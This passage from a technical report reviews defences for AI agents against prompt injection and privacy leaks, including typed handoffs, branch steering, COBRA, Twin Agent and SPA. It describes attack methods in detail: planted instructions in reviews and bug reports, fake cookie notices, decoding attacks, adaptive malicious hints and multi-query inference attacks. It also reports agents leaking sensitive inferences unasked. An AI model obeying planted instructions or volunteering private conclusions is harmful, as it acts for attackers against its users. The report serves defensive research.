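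If the researcher needs only the total, the clinic can count the smokers itself and add noise to the count. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so noise with an average size of 1 is enough for ε = 1, which hardly matters in a count of 3,000. The clinic still can't answer an unlimited number of questions. If it wants to release 100 different counts within the same total of ε = 1, it can give each count ε = 0.01, but the average error in each then rises to 100.

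For a single order, the errors can't average out. At ε = 1, refund_allowed would reject 27% of the customers who qualify and approve 27% of those who don't. Mardziel and colleagues take a value of ε = 0.1 from the differential-privacy literature and calculate that a yes-or-no answer about Bob's birthday would be right about 52% of the time, and the birthday service would send him greetings on most days of the year. The shop could raise ε to 4.6 and be right 99% of the time, but then the answer would hide almost nothing. Hiding the answer would also protect nobody in this case, because the customer is entitled to know whether she can have her money back.

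Another drawback of differential privacy, according to Mardziel and colleagues, is that it has to assume every answer reveals as much as its ε allows, so the service reaches its limit after a fixed amount of use. Belief tracking records what each answer actually revealed, so the service can continue if the answers revealed little. But belief tracking relies on the bank's judgment of what its callers already know, and the bank has to decide whether getting that wrong worries it more than running out of answers.

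### Charging mainly for "yes"

Some callers ask a long series of questions and expect nearly every answer to be "no". For example, the shop might ask each night, for each of 1,000 products, whether more than 200 customers have complained about it. If every answer used up part of ε, the shop would have to add so much noise that the results would be useless. With the sparse vector technique, the "no" answers use up almost none of ε.

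The service adds random noise to the threshold and keeps that noisy threshold until it answers "yes". For each product, it adds fresh noise to the number of complaints and answers "yes" if the noisy number exceeds the noisy threshold. It reveals neither number. After a "yes", it draws new noise for the threshold and starts another round. If each round uses ε of the budget, a service that stops after its third "yes" uses 3ε in total, however many times it has answered "no".

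The service saves privacy budget by comparing every count with the same noisy threshold. Adding or removing one customer's complaints changes each count by at most 1. If the threshold's noise were also higher by 1, every count below the threshold would stay below it, and all the "no" answers would stay the same. The noise on one threshold therefore hides the customer's effect on all of them. This doesn't work for a "yes", because the count has to stay above the threshold, so each "yes" uses up some of the privacy budget.

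The "no" answers still reduce accuracy, because among 1,000 random errors a few will be large. With the standard amounts of noise at ε = 1, the shop can be 95% sure that all the answers up to the first "yes" are right, except for products whose count is within about 85 of the threshold. It would notice a product with 300 complaints but might miss one with 220. The technique also depends on how the caller phrases the question. If someone asks whether fewer than 200 customers have complained, nearly every answer is "yes", and the budget runs out after three products.

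For a question about one customer, the count is either 0 or 1, and noise of this size would hide the difference. The bank could use the sparse vector technique to watch for unusual numbers of overdrawn accounts, but it would not help with balance_at_least.

### A ledger for written answers

Counting the possible outcomes isn't useful when an answer consists of whole sentences, because there are far too many. In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much private data changes the wording. In their setting, a user's device holds a private document and a small language model, and a larger, more capable model in the cloud helps write the answer. They want to limit what the cloud's operator learns about the document. The device corresponds to the shop's back end, and the cloud model is the outsider.

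Such pairs of models can leak data that never appears in the answer. A common way to speed up text generation is to have a small model draft the next few words and a large one accept or reject them. If the small model has read the user's bank statement, it may draft "your balance of $12,480 covers it". Even if the large model, running in the cloud, rejects the draft and the user sees a harmless answer, the cloud has already received the balance.

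Their system, ADLER, sends the cloud only the user-approved input, such as the question, and the answer written so far. The cloud returns the probabilities of the next token. The device shifts these towards what the private document supports and picks the token itself. A ledger on the device then charges for the shift:

```
charge = Σ μ(x) · ln( μ(x) / p(x) )
```

Here p(x) is the probability of token x based on the cloud's reply alone, μ(x) is its probability after the device has taken the document into account, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the document makes no difference, the charge is zero. If the cloud's reply gives "No" a probability of 90% and "Yes" 10%, and the document reverses these figures, the charge is about 1.76 nats. Once an answer has used up its budget, the device stops using the document to shift the probabilities and finishes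 the answer, so the user gets a less informed answer instead of a refusal.

To check the system for leaks, Yuan and colleagues hid a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents and asked for the code in half of them. With ordinary drafting, no answer contained the code, but rejected drafts carried the whole code to the cloud in 5 of the 48 sessions. With ADLER, the code reached the cloud only as part of the answer. This result from 48 sessions is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to 6%.

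The answers themselves revealed the code in 46 of the 48 sessions when ADLER had no budget, and in none with a budget of 4 or 16 nats. Only the smaller budget provides a useful guarantee. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats of information, so a budget of 16 nats would be enough to disclose all of it, while a budget of 4 nats limits the cloud's chance of guessing it to 34%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the user would have to set a budget of 0.006 nats, which would let the document have almost no influence on the answer.

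The effect of the budget on usefulness depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues used 300 school mathematics problems in which the numbers were private and the cloud saw only placeholders. These are the results for the smaller of their two device models in a single run:

| Budget per answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 16 nats | 1% |
| 32 nats | 6% |
| 64 nats | 49% |
| unlimited | 75% |

The cloud model alone also solved about 1%, so a budget of 16 nats removed the benefit completely. Worked solutions use up the budget quickly because they repeat private numbers at many steps. Questions about documents had shorter answers, two-thirds of which used no more than 16 nats, so the same budget made little difference there. But the small model often added little useful information on those tasks anyway.

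In a simpler design, the cloud wrote a short program with placeholders for the numbers, and the device ran it on the real numbers without sending anything back. This solved 69% of the problems, close to the unlimited result, and disclosed nothing about the numbers. The program does much the same job as refund_allowed, except that its result goes to the user. Yuan and colleagues recommend this design for calculations of this kind to anyone who can't accept ADLER's disclosures.

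The amounts recorded in the ledger add up when a user asks several questions about the same document, so a budget that resets with every answer has the same weakness as the tutor's resetting rule. Yuan and colleagues advise keeping one ledger per document. They leave out timing, which may depend on what the device computes from the private text.

### Information budgets in agent software

Agents that use tools could in principle carry a similar ledger through everything they do. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon for running many agents at once. The system enforces budgets on how many calls an agent makes, how many bytes it sends and how often it wakes up. A parent agent can give its children only a share of its own budget, so starting more agents doesn't increase the total. This closes one of the gaps in the bank's count of questions, but the budgets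 don't measure how much the calls and bytes reveal about a particular secret.

An appendix describes a design for this. Every source of data would carry a label, such as "payroll", and the system would record how many bytes with each label an agent has read and how many bytes it has sent out since. The agent can have leaked at most the smaller of the two totals. For example, an agent that reads 64 bytes of payroll data and then sends two requests of 50 bytes each can have leaked at most 64 bytes. The system has to count the bytes when the agent reads them because, as with FIDES, nobody can trace the data through the model.

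Under this design, an agent with access to private data could pass on a decision by choosing from a list of N options written by a second agent, which has access to the internet but not to the data. The first agent would reply only with the number of its choice, so the reply would reveal at most log₂ N bits, however much the agent had read. If the options were "refund", "decline" and "staff", the limit would be the same as for one call to refund_allowed. The limit holds only if the second agent wrote the options without using any private data.

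Eisenach and colleagues have not built this part of the system. In the version they tested, an agent allowed to read the payroll and fetch public web pages can hide salary figures in the web addresses it requests, as long as it stays within its limits on calls and bytes.

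## Experiments with agents that receive only typed answers

FIDES can give its agent a Boolean answer about untrusted text, but its published tests did not measure the effect of this. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built three agents around the same idea in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2026) and compared each with an ordinary agent doing the same job.

Jacob and colleagues kept Willison's split between a quarantined model and a privileged agent, but let the quarantined model send the agent four types of value: a whole number, a decimal number, true or false, or one item from a list the developer wrote in advance. They chose these types because an attacker cannot write a command in any of them. They call the values passed between the two models a handoff and enforce its form with the model provider's structured-output feature. Free text can still travel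 in opaque variables.

A handoff may contain several values, including lists, but the developer has to cap the length of each list. Without a cap, an attacker could try what Jacob and colleagues call a decoding attack. If each number stands for a letter, a list of 200 numbers can spell out an instruction, and the privileged agent, being a language model, may decode and obey it. The developer should also give every number a range, because a single number with no upper limit can encode a paragraph in a few hundred digits.

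### Shopping, scheduling and bug fixing

The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, and must buy an item that matches a customer's request. WebShop has no product reviews, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some. The ordinary agent reads the reviews in full. The protected agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each review, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is, and uses the median scores. In the attack, one review contains a false legal warning that tells the agent to leave the page and buy something else. The test used 500 requests with five attempts at each. A request counted as completed if the agent earned full marks in three of the five.

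The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. Jacob and colleagues invented calendars for 200 people and paired them to create 100 email threads. The quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots, and the agent compares the list with its user's calendar. A separate model writes the replies and never reads the incoming emails. In the attack, the other person asks for the user's full calendar. Every event description contained a marker word, and the attack counted as successful if that word appeared in any email the agent sent.

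The bug-fixing agent is tested on 180 real bug reports for open-source software from the public benchmark SWE-bench Lite. The quarantined model reads the report, explores the code and returns a bug category from a list of about fifty, an estimate of the repair's size, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place consists of a file number, a line range and a role, such as "suspected to contain the bug". A planning model that has not read the report uses this handoff to write three repair plans. Another quarantined model compares the plans with the report and returns only the number of the best one. The privileged agent then repairs the code, and the benchmark's tests check the result. The attack adds text to the report requesting an unrelated new file.

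| Task | Model | Completed, ordinary agent | Completed, typed answers | Attacks succeeding, ordinary agent | Attacks succeeding, typed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the planted instruction never reaches the agent that acts. The runs mainly confirm that the software implements the design correctly. The small gains in shopping and scheduling amount to three requests in 500 and one thread in 100, so they are probably due to chance.

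With only typed answers, bug fixing lost 42 of its 123 completed tasks, about a third. The calendar agent needs only a meeting time from an email, and a time slot expresses that completely. A bug report, however, explains in words what the program should have done, often with an example. The agent can learn where to look from a category and a range of lines, but not that a function should return an empty list when it finds nothing. Jacob and colleagues also attribute the loss to this missing context. Even this handoff took considerable testing on a separate set of 52 reports.

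The shopping result does not show whether two scores preserve what a buyer would learn from real reviews. WebShop grades a purchase by whether the product has the requested features and price, and the protected agent still reads the rest of the product page in full, so it could do well without learning anything from the invented reviews.

### Branch steering

Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that give the quarantined model false information, although they acknowledge that such attacks can do harm. As in the earlier injury question, a Boolean that carries no instruction can still be wrong, and an attacker who controls it controls the agent's next step.

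*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "branch steering" for attacks in which planted data makes an approved plan take the branch an attacker wants. Prompt injection in the usual sense instead makes an agent do something its plan never contained. A system such as CaMeL prevents the usual kind because the privileged model writes the whole plan before the system reads any untrusted data, but it does not ensure that the data used to choose between the plan's branches is true.

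Foerster and colleagues studied computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so its plan must cover everything that might appear there. At each uncertain point, the plan includes a yes-or-no question such as "is a cookie banner visible?" A quarantined model describes the screen, another compares the description with the question, and ordinary code follows the matching branch. Each check gives an attacker another answer to falsify, and these plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

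Two demonstrated attacks worked without adding a step to the agent's plan. In the first, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. In the second, small changes to the pixels of an advertisement made the quarantined model return the wrong location for the agent to click.

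Foerster and colleagues then tried two defences based on a second opinion. One compared the screenshot with the web page's underlying code. It caught the fake cookie notice in a simple type of advertisement but missed it in a type that let the attacker write more of the code. The other used an independent model to check the quarantined model's answer. This model could not reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate work, and the pixel attack evaded it even at a setting that raised many false alarms.

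The isolated agents also completed fewer tasks. Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. This figure comes from 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, and counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, the agent solved 28%. The lower figure is more relevant to tasks such as purchases, which an agent cannot keep repeating until one attempt works.

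### Separate limits for each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, COBRA, which limits what each branch of a plan can do because an attacker may influence the answers. The privileged model writes the plan from the user's request, then specifies which websites, tools and values each branch may use. If the task depends on a critical value that neither the user nor an approved source has supplied, COBRA asks the user before it starts. While the plan runs, ordinary code checks every outgoing web request and MCP call against the current branch's limits. For example, if a branch permits a payment of 40 dollars, the code blocks a request for 80, regardless of what the quarantined model reports from the screen.

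Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks that include bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to medical doses. None of its 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA. They could also run 74 of the cases on agents without COBRA. By their weighted averages, 94.4% of attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a plain two-model design like the one Foerster and colleagues used. COBRA kept 97% of the plain design's performance on tasks without an attack, and blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 such runs.

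The 89.5% figure shows that planted data can steer an approved plan very often, but it does not measure how often a typical model gives a wrong Boolean. The attacks include false payment details and redirected requests as well as wrong branches. The quarantined model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, was also a small model for reading screens, and a stronger one might be harder to fool.

COBRA's result of zero successful attacks depends partly on the scoring, which counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment. If the privileged model sets a limit too generously, an attacker can do damage within it that the benchmark doesn't count. The benchmark is therefore a better test of how reliably COBRA enforces limits than of whether the limits are right.

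In tests on other researchers' benchmarks, COBRA's protection depended heavily on how detailed its limits were. One test used 14 attacks designed to make the agent perform an unauthorised operation on a website it was allowed to visit. All 14 succeeded when COBRA had only a list of the websites the agent could contact. None succeeded when COBRA also had a list of approved operations for each site, but few websites publish such a list.

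COBRA also cannot check a value that never appears in an outgoing request. Suppose a user says, "Buy it if it costs at most 50 dollars." If the checkout request contains only the product number, COBRA has to rely on the price the quarantined model read from the screen. An attacker who can place a false price in an advertisement or a review might still influence the purchase.

Capable models complete fewer tasks under this protection. On 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet-5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. Kimi K2.5 fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. The small UI-TARS model improved from 23.5% to 36.8%, but only because COBRA added GPT-5 to do the planning.

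### A refund that depends on the customer's words

The refund rule at the start of this report is safe from branch steering as long as it uses only the shop's own delivery date, final-sale flag and price. The customer can write what she likes in the return_reason field without changing the answer. This changes as soon as the rule uses her text. Here are two additions the shop might make:

```
# A: a late refund for goods that arrived damaged
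if days > 30 and says_damaged(order.return_reason):
    return "yes"

# B: a person handles any reported injury
if says_injury(order.return_reason):
    return "staff"
```

Both functions ask a quarantined model for a Boolean. With rule A, a customer whose 30 days have passed can get her money back by falsely writing that the coat arrived torn. She doesn't need prompt injection or any other trick against the model, which correctly reports that her text describes damage and returns a valid typed answer. A better model would give the same answer because the text contains no evidence of whether she is telling the truth.

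The customer has much less to gain from lying under rule B, the injury check. Inventing an injury takes up some staff time, and hiding one gets her only an ordinary refund. The shop can therefore let her text make the outcome more cautious, but it should require other evidence before releasing money because of what she wrote. For rule A, that evidence could be the courier's damage report or an inspection of the returned coat.

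Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent had some protection against false reviews because it used the median score of several reviews. If a product has nine reviews, an attacker who writes one of them can shift the median only slightly. An agent that handles refunds usually lacks this protection because a refund request tends to contain only one account of what happened, written by the person who wants the money.

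COBRA's separate limits are still useful here. The payment tool can take the order number from the customer's session, the amount from the order record and the destination from the original payment. If a false statement leads the agent to approve a refund, the loss is at most the price of one order, and the money cannot go to a stranger's account.

### Short hints instead of fixed types

The loss in bug fixing suggests that some tasks need more information than typed answers can carry. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested a looser limit in *Twin Agent*, which allows free text but keeps it very short. Three of them had also worked on the typed handoffs.

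Their system has an Explore Agent, which reads untrusted text but cannot carry out consequential actions, and a Safe Agent, which can carry out those actions but cannot read that text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters. Because the Explore Agent knows what the Safe Agent already knows, it can include only what would help with the next step. A separate language model blocks hints that look like prompt injections, and the Safe Agent is instructed not to treat hints as commands.

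A hint can carry far more information than a typed answer. With the 64-symbol alphabet used earlier for the shop's internal note, 100 characters can hold 600 bits, which is easily enough for a short instruction, and the agent may receive a new hint at every step. The design relies on the assumption that capable models rarely obey an injection this short, especially one worded to get past the check. Hu and colleagues state that the design offers no formal guarantee.

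They tested it on 232 bug reports with planted instructions, on AgentDojo, and on 60 customer-management and finance tasks from a benchmark called DecodingTrust-Agent. For AgentDojo they allowed hints of 200 characters. Each pair of figures gives the share of tasks completed, then the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Test | Model | Ordinary agent | Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% / 97.0% | 62.5% / 0.0% |
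| AgentDojo | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 61.9% / 41.5% | 62.9% / 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% / 10.0% | 95.0% / 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.7% / 26.7% | 93.3% / 3.3% |

In bug fixing, a strict two-model design that passed nothing to the privileged agent completed no tasks, because the agent had no description of the bug. Adding short hints raised performance to the ordinary agent's level, at about twice the cost per task. The earlier fall from 68.3% to 45.0% with typed answers came from a different selection of reports, so the results are not exactly comparable. But both experiments used GPT-5.2 on the same benchmark, and the gap is large enough to suggest that short explanations help a great deal.

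A loss in one of the four AgentDojo environments is not visible in the average. Completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on the Slack tasks but rose on the travel, banking and office tasks.

Hu and colleagues also tested their bug-fixing system against an attacker who knows its design. They used a language model to refine short malicious hints over 100 rounds, then planted text in the bug reports that told the Explore Agent to copy such a hint word for word. In a separate test, the Explore Agent obeyed every time. In the complete system, malicious hints got past the check at least once in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 tasks (4.7% of the total). When they ran those 11 tasks five more times each, no attack succeeded. An attack's success therefore seems to depend partly on chance, but an attacker who can file many bug reports can try many times.

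For the shop, a typed answer is still better when it tells the agent enough. The agent needs to know whether a complaint mentions an injury. A 100-character hint would add little to that answer and would give the customer room to write a short command.

### Plans that no later answer can change

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, went in the opposite direction and let even less reach the planning model. They were concerned with agents that keep results between requests, because an instruction planted during one request can reach the model in a later one. Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent, for example, copies the other person's description of the meeting into the user's calendar through an opaque variable, without reading it. But the agent also has permission to read the calendar, so it may find the planted text there when it arranges the next meeting. The calendar test did not cover this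 because each run dealt with a single meeting.

SPA calls its planning model once per request. The model writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, including calls to tools, questions to a quarantined model and branches. The planning model never receives a tool's output. SPA stores the results of earlier requests with their labels, and the planning model receives only a description of each result, such as "the Acme invoice". When the plan runs, ordinary code fetches the invoice and its original label.

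SPA checks every possible path through a plan before the plan runs. If untrusted data determines which branch runs, SPA treats every action in that branch as untrusted. Suppose the shop's plan has the quarantined model check whether the complaint reports an injury, then issues the refund if the answer is `false`. If the shop allows only trusted data to influence `issue_refund`, SPA rejects the plan before the model reads the complaint. SPA makes no exception for Booleans, although FIDES could. This rule protects against branch steering, but it also forbids a large class of useful plans.

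Girrens and Wang measured the cost on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. These are the results when the planner knows which tools are available:

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several linked requests | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several linked requests | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

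In the single-request test, the checks stopped four of 949 attacks but also reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Writing the plan in advance had already stopped almost all the other attacks. About 53% of the runs with checks on ended when SPA rejected the plan, usually because an untrusted result would have gone into a tool that required trusted input. In the test with linked requests, AgentDojo recorded two travel runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected their plans.

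The label checks would matter more against attacks that falsify data without adding instructions, such as a false account number on an invoice. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack hardly tests the risk from stored data. When they turned the checks off and let the planner read stored results in full, attack success rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%, and completion rose from 62.5% to 65.9%. An attack designed to wait for a later request might produce a larger difference.

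They suggest that future systems could recover some of the lost tasks by endorsing a value after an explicit check, much as FIDES does when its policy accepts an untrusted Boolean.

### The choice of attacks and models

Most of these experiments used a fixed set of planted texts. That choice hardly affects whether an instruction can reach the privileged agent, because typed answers leave no room for one, however the attacker words it. It does strongly affect how often the quarantined model returns a wrong value, which Jacob and colleagues did not score. With Twin Agent, attack success on bug-fixing tasks rose from zero to 4.7% once the attack took account of the defence. STEER-Bench assumes an attacker who knows how COBRA works but cannot see the particular plan or adapt to it.

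The shopping and calendar figures come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat of either test with a later model. A newer model might resist more of the attacks on the ordinary agent, which would make the benefit of typed answers look smaller. It might also repair more software from a category and a few line numbers, so restricting it to typed answers would reduce its performance less.

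However, newer models do not resist every attack. GPT-5.2 followed planted instructions in at least 97% of the undefended bug-fixing runs in both studies, but in only 10% of the DecodingTrust-Agent tasks. Coding agents routinely create files, so a planted request to create one may not look suspicious. A model's resistance in one kind of task is therefore not evidence that it is safe in another.

The results with Sonnet-5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash are more recent, but they address different questions. The Sonnet-5 results show how much performance a capable model loses in computer use when it has to follow a strict plan, and the Gemini-3.5-Flash results show how well that model performs with short hints. For the shop, the most useful missing experiment would be to give a current model thousands of genuine and manipulated complaints, ask whether each reports an injury, and count how often the manipulation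 changes the answer.

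## Experiments in which harmless answers are combined

Planted instructions and false data caused the failures described so far. An agent can also reveal something private even when every answer it receives is true, every caller is entitled to ask, and nobody has tampered with the data. Several harmless answers about one person can together point to a fact that none of them states. Four recent studies bear on whether language models draw such conclusions themselves or help someone else draw them.

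### Three answers about one customer

Suppose the shop also sells medical supplies, which it never refunds. Marta Lindqvist has returned a box anyway, and an employee asks an agent to send it back to her. The agent uses three services. The first gives the reason for refusing the refund, which determines how the warehouse packs the box. The second gives the type of delivery address, because some places accept parcels only at certain hours. The third gives whether the order is a repeat order, in which case the box can travel with her next delivery.

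```
refusal_reason("90655")    "medical goods"
delivery_type("90655")     "clinic"
is_recurring("90655")      "yes"
```

None of these answers says that Marta is ill. To see what they reveal together, take an invented set of customers, 2% of whom have a long-term illness:

| Answer | Share of ill customers | Share of other customers | Chance of illness after this answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "medical goods" | 60% | 5% | 20% |
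| "clinic" | 20% | 2% | 17% |
| recurring order | 60% | 15% | 8% |

If the answers are independent of each other within each group, the odds multiply:

```
ill     2 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.60   =  0.144
other  98 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.15   =  0.0147

chance of illness after all three answers:  about 91%
```

This calculation can also be badly wrong. Suppose one customer in 100 is a nurse who has supplies delivered to her clinic every month. She would produce the same three answers, and the percentages in the table could stay unchanged, but only about one in eight customers with these answers would be ill. An agent that concludes Marta is ill may therefore spread a falsehood about her health.

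Her supposed illness could be revealed in two ways. An employee might ask for these three answers to find out whether she is ill. Or an employee might only want the box sent back, and the agent, which needs all three answers for the job, might mention in its note to the courier that the customer seems to be seriously ill.

To stop the curious employee, the shop has to limit what one caller can learn about one customer, using a budget or belief tracking that covers all three services together. Making the agent more discreet would not help, because he can draw the conclusion himself. A limit on questions would not prevent the careless note, because the agent asked only what its job required. The shop should instead keep the three facts out of the agent's context. A single service could read them all, plan the delivery in code and return only "booked". The shop could also replace the free-text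 note with a form that has fixed fields for packing and delivery times.

### A caller who chooses the questions

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested what a curious caller can learn by combining harmless answers. In their experiments, the caller is an attacker who questions several agents, each holding one harmless table. For example, one table matches customer numbers to names, another lists the medical devices bought under each customer number, and a third contains insurance claims. From all three, the attacker learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and infers that he is checking himself for heart trouble.

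Patil and colleagues used the model Qwen3-32B as the attacker and gave it a correct plan for each scenario, listing which agent to ask for what. Its success rate therefore approximates the most that such an attacker could achieve, not how often a model would plan the attack unaided. The 119 scenarios also included harmless conclusions that required combining answers in the same way, because a defence that refuses everything would be useless.

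The experiments compared several ways of instructing the agents that hold the tables. The simplest only told each agent to reason step by step about its own data. Another gave each agent a description of the dangerous combination and the history of earlier questions. In the "theory of mind" defence, the agent also estimated what the questioner already knew and was trying to find out. In self-voting, one agent judged the same question several times. In the collaborative defence, the agents pooled their histories and voted. Under both voting schemes, a single vote to block was enough.

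In each pair below, the first figure is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the questioner succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Dangerous combination and history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
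| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Collaborative vote | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

In the top row, with Qwen3-32B guarding the data, the attacker failed in 31.1% of the sensitive scenarios, but honest questioners also failed in 31.1% of the harmless ones. Gemini-2.5-pro's two rates also match. These models apparently did not distinguish between the two kinds of question, and many of the attacker's failures may have been ordinary mistakes rather than successful defenses. GPT-5 did distinguish between them without any special instructions. When told the dangerous combination and the history, it stopped 92.1% of the attacks with no loss on harmless questions. The same information made little difference to the other two models.

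The instructions for the stronger defences name the combination to protect and explain that a caller may have some of its parts but not all of them. Somebody at the shop would therefore have to realise in advance that medical goods, a clinic and a recurring order together point to an illness. Ordinary code can then do the job more reliably than a vote among models, by recording which of the three services an employee has used for each customer and refusing the third, whatever the earlier answers were. Code can't recognise a dangerous combination that nobody has listed, but these experiments don't show that models can either.

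Database assistants, which turn questions in everyday language into SQL and return the results, face the same kind of caller. In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave such assistants a written rule, for example that nobody may see students' names together with their learning disabilities. The assistant sees the rule and the earlier questions and must decide whether answering the newest question would complete a leak. A user might request the names of all students, then the names of those without a disability. Both lists comply with the rule, but the names missing from the second list reveal which students have a disability. The tracker relies on the same subtraction, applied to totals instead of names.

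Liu and colleagues call this a complement query. It is one of nine classes of attack in their benchmark, ShieldSQL, which has 540 examples averaging about two questions each. In other classes, the attacker uses the highest and lowest values in a column (extreme-value ordering), narrows the search step by step (progressive targeting), or works backwards from totals and averages (aggregation inference). In attention redirection, the attacker inserts unrelated questions between the ones that matter.

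They also trained a small model, Llama3-8B, to recognise these attacks. First they had a larger model generate about 29,000 example conversations with written reasoning about the privacy risk and the SQL. Then they trained the small model to prefer responses that got both right over responses that got either wrong. The upper rows show the percentage of attacks each model refused, and the last row the percentage of safe examples it allowed:

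| Class | Llama3-8B, untrained | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement queries | 52.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| Extreme-value ordering | 63.3 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Progressive targeting | 32.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Aggregation inference | 53.3 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Attention redirection | 52.8 | 41.7 | 63.9 |
| Safe examples allowed | 57.3 | 90.7 | 84.3 |

The percentages imply only 25 to 36 examples in each of these attack classes, so small differences are unreliable. But GPT-4o missed more than half of the attention redirection attacks, and even the trained model missed about a third, so this weakness is large enough to take seriously. A ledger kept in code would not have this problem, because irrelevant questions do not erase its record of the relevant ones.

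The trained model's results on ShieldSQL probably overstate its ability, because its training examples were generated in the same way and covered the same classes of attack. On an older benchmark, SecureSQL, it judged 64.4% of cases correctly, up from 54.9% before training. Its usefulness was also limited, as it returned the correct result for only 34% of the harmless questions in ShieldSQL, up from 27% before training. Liu and colleagues compared it with differential privacy, which they credited with nearly perfect security, but the noise this method adds left none of the harmless questions with an exactly correct result.

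Both studies used a language model to decide when to refuse, and both found that it missed some attacks and refused some honest callers. Liu and colleagues measured only whether the assistant refused, not whether a person or another model could work out the secret from its answers.

### An agent that draws the conclusion unasked

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, by Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), studies leaks that happen without anyone attacking the agent. In its opening example, an assistant prepares a weekly expense report by reading the user's bank statement, calendar, contacts and search history. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch appointment, a contact entry that identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It then writes in the report, which goes to the user's manager, that the user may be looking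 for another job.

For their benchmark, Qiao and colleagues generated 1,000 fictional tasks of this kind. In each task, the hidden conclusion had to be sensitive, and no single tool result could support it, but at least two together had to. The agent received a request and descriptions of six tools, chose which to use, and wrote its answer from their stored results. Each task required two to five of the tools, and the result from each required tool contained both information needed for the task and a fragment of the hidden conclusion. An answer counted as a leak if it stated or clearly implied the conclusion, which the user had not asked for and the task did not require.

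A 2026 revision of the paper reports tests of six models with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. On average, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked the conclusion in 88.6%. Leak rates ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Leaks became more common as tasks required more results, rising from 78.7% of tasks with two results to 93.4% of tasks with five.

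Four of the models also ran with reasoning switched on, which reduced leaks in their final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%. But the sensitive conclusion appeared in 82.4% of the reasoning texts, and in 11% of all runs it appeared only there. A company that stores an agent's reasoning in its logs, or shows it to users, could therefore disclose a conclusion that the agent left out of its answer.

Privacy instructions reduced leaks only a little. With reasoning off, three different instructions left the leak rate between 86.7% and 88.0%. With reasoning on, an instruction to report only what the task needed lowered the leak rate to 69.8%, but task completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. With an instruction to follow privacy law and policy, the leak rate was 73.3% and task completion was 99.0%.

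Training reduced leaks more than privacy instructions did. Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,500 examples of discreet answers, then on 1,800 pairs in which one answer was discreet and the other leaked, gave needless detail or refused too much. On a separate set of 500 tasks, the share with leaks fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, while the share completed fell by 1.4 percentage points. The best privacy instruction reduced the share with leaks to 74.0% on the same set.

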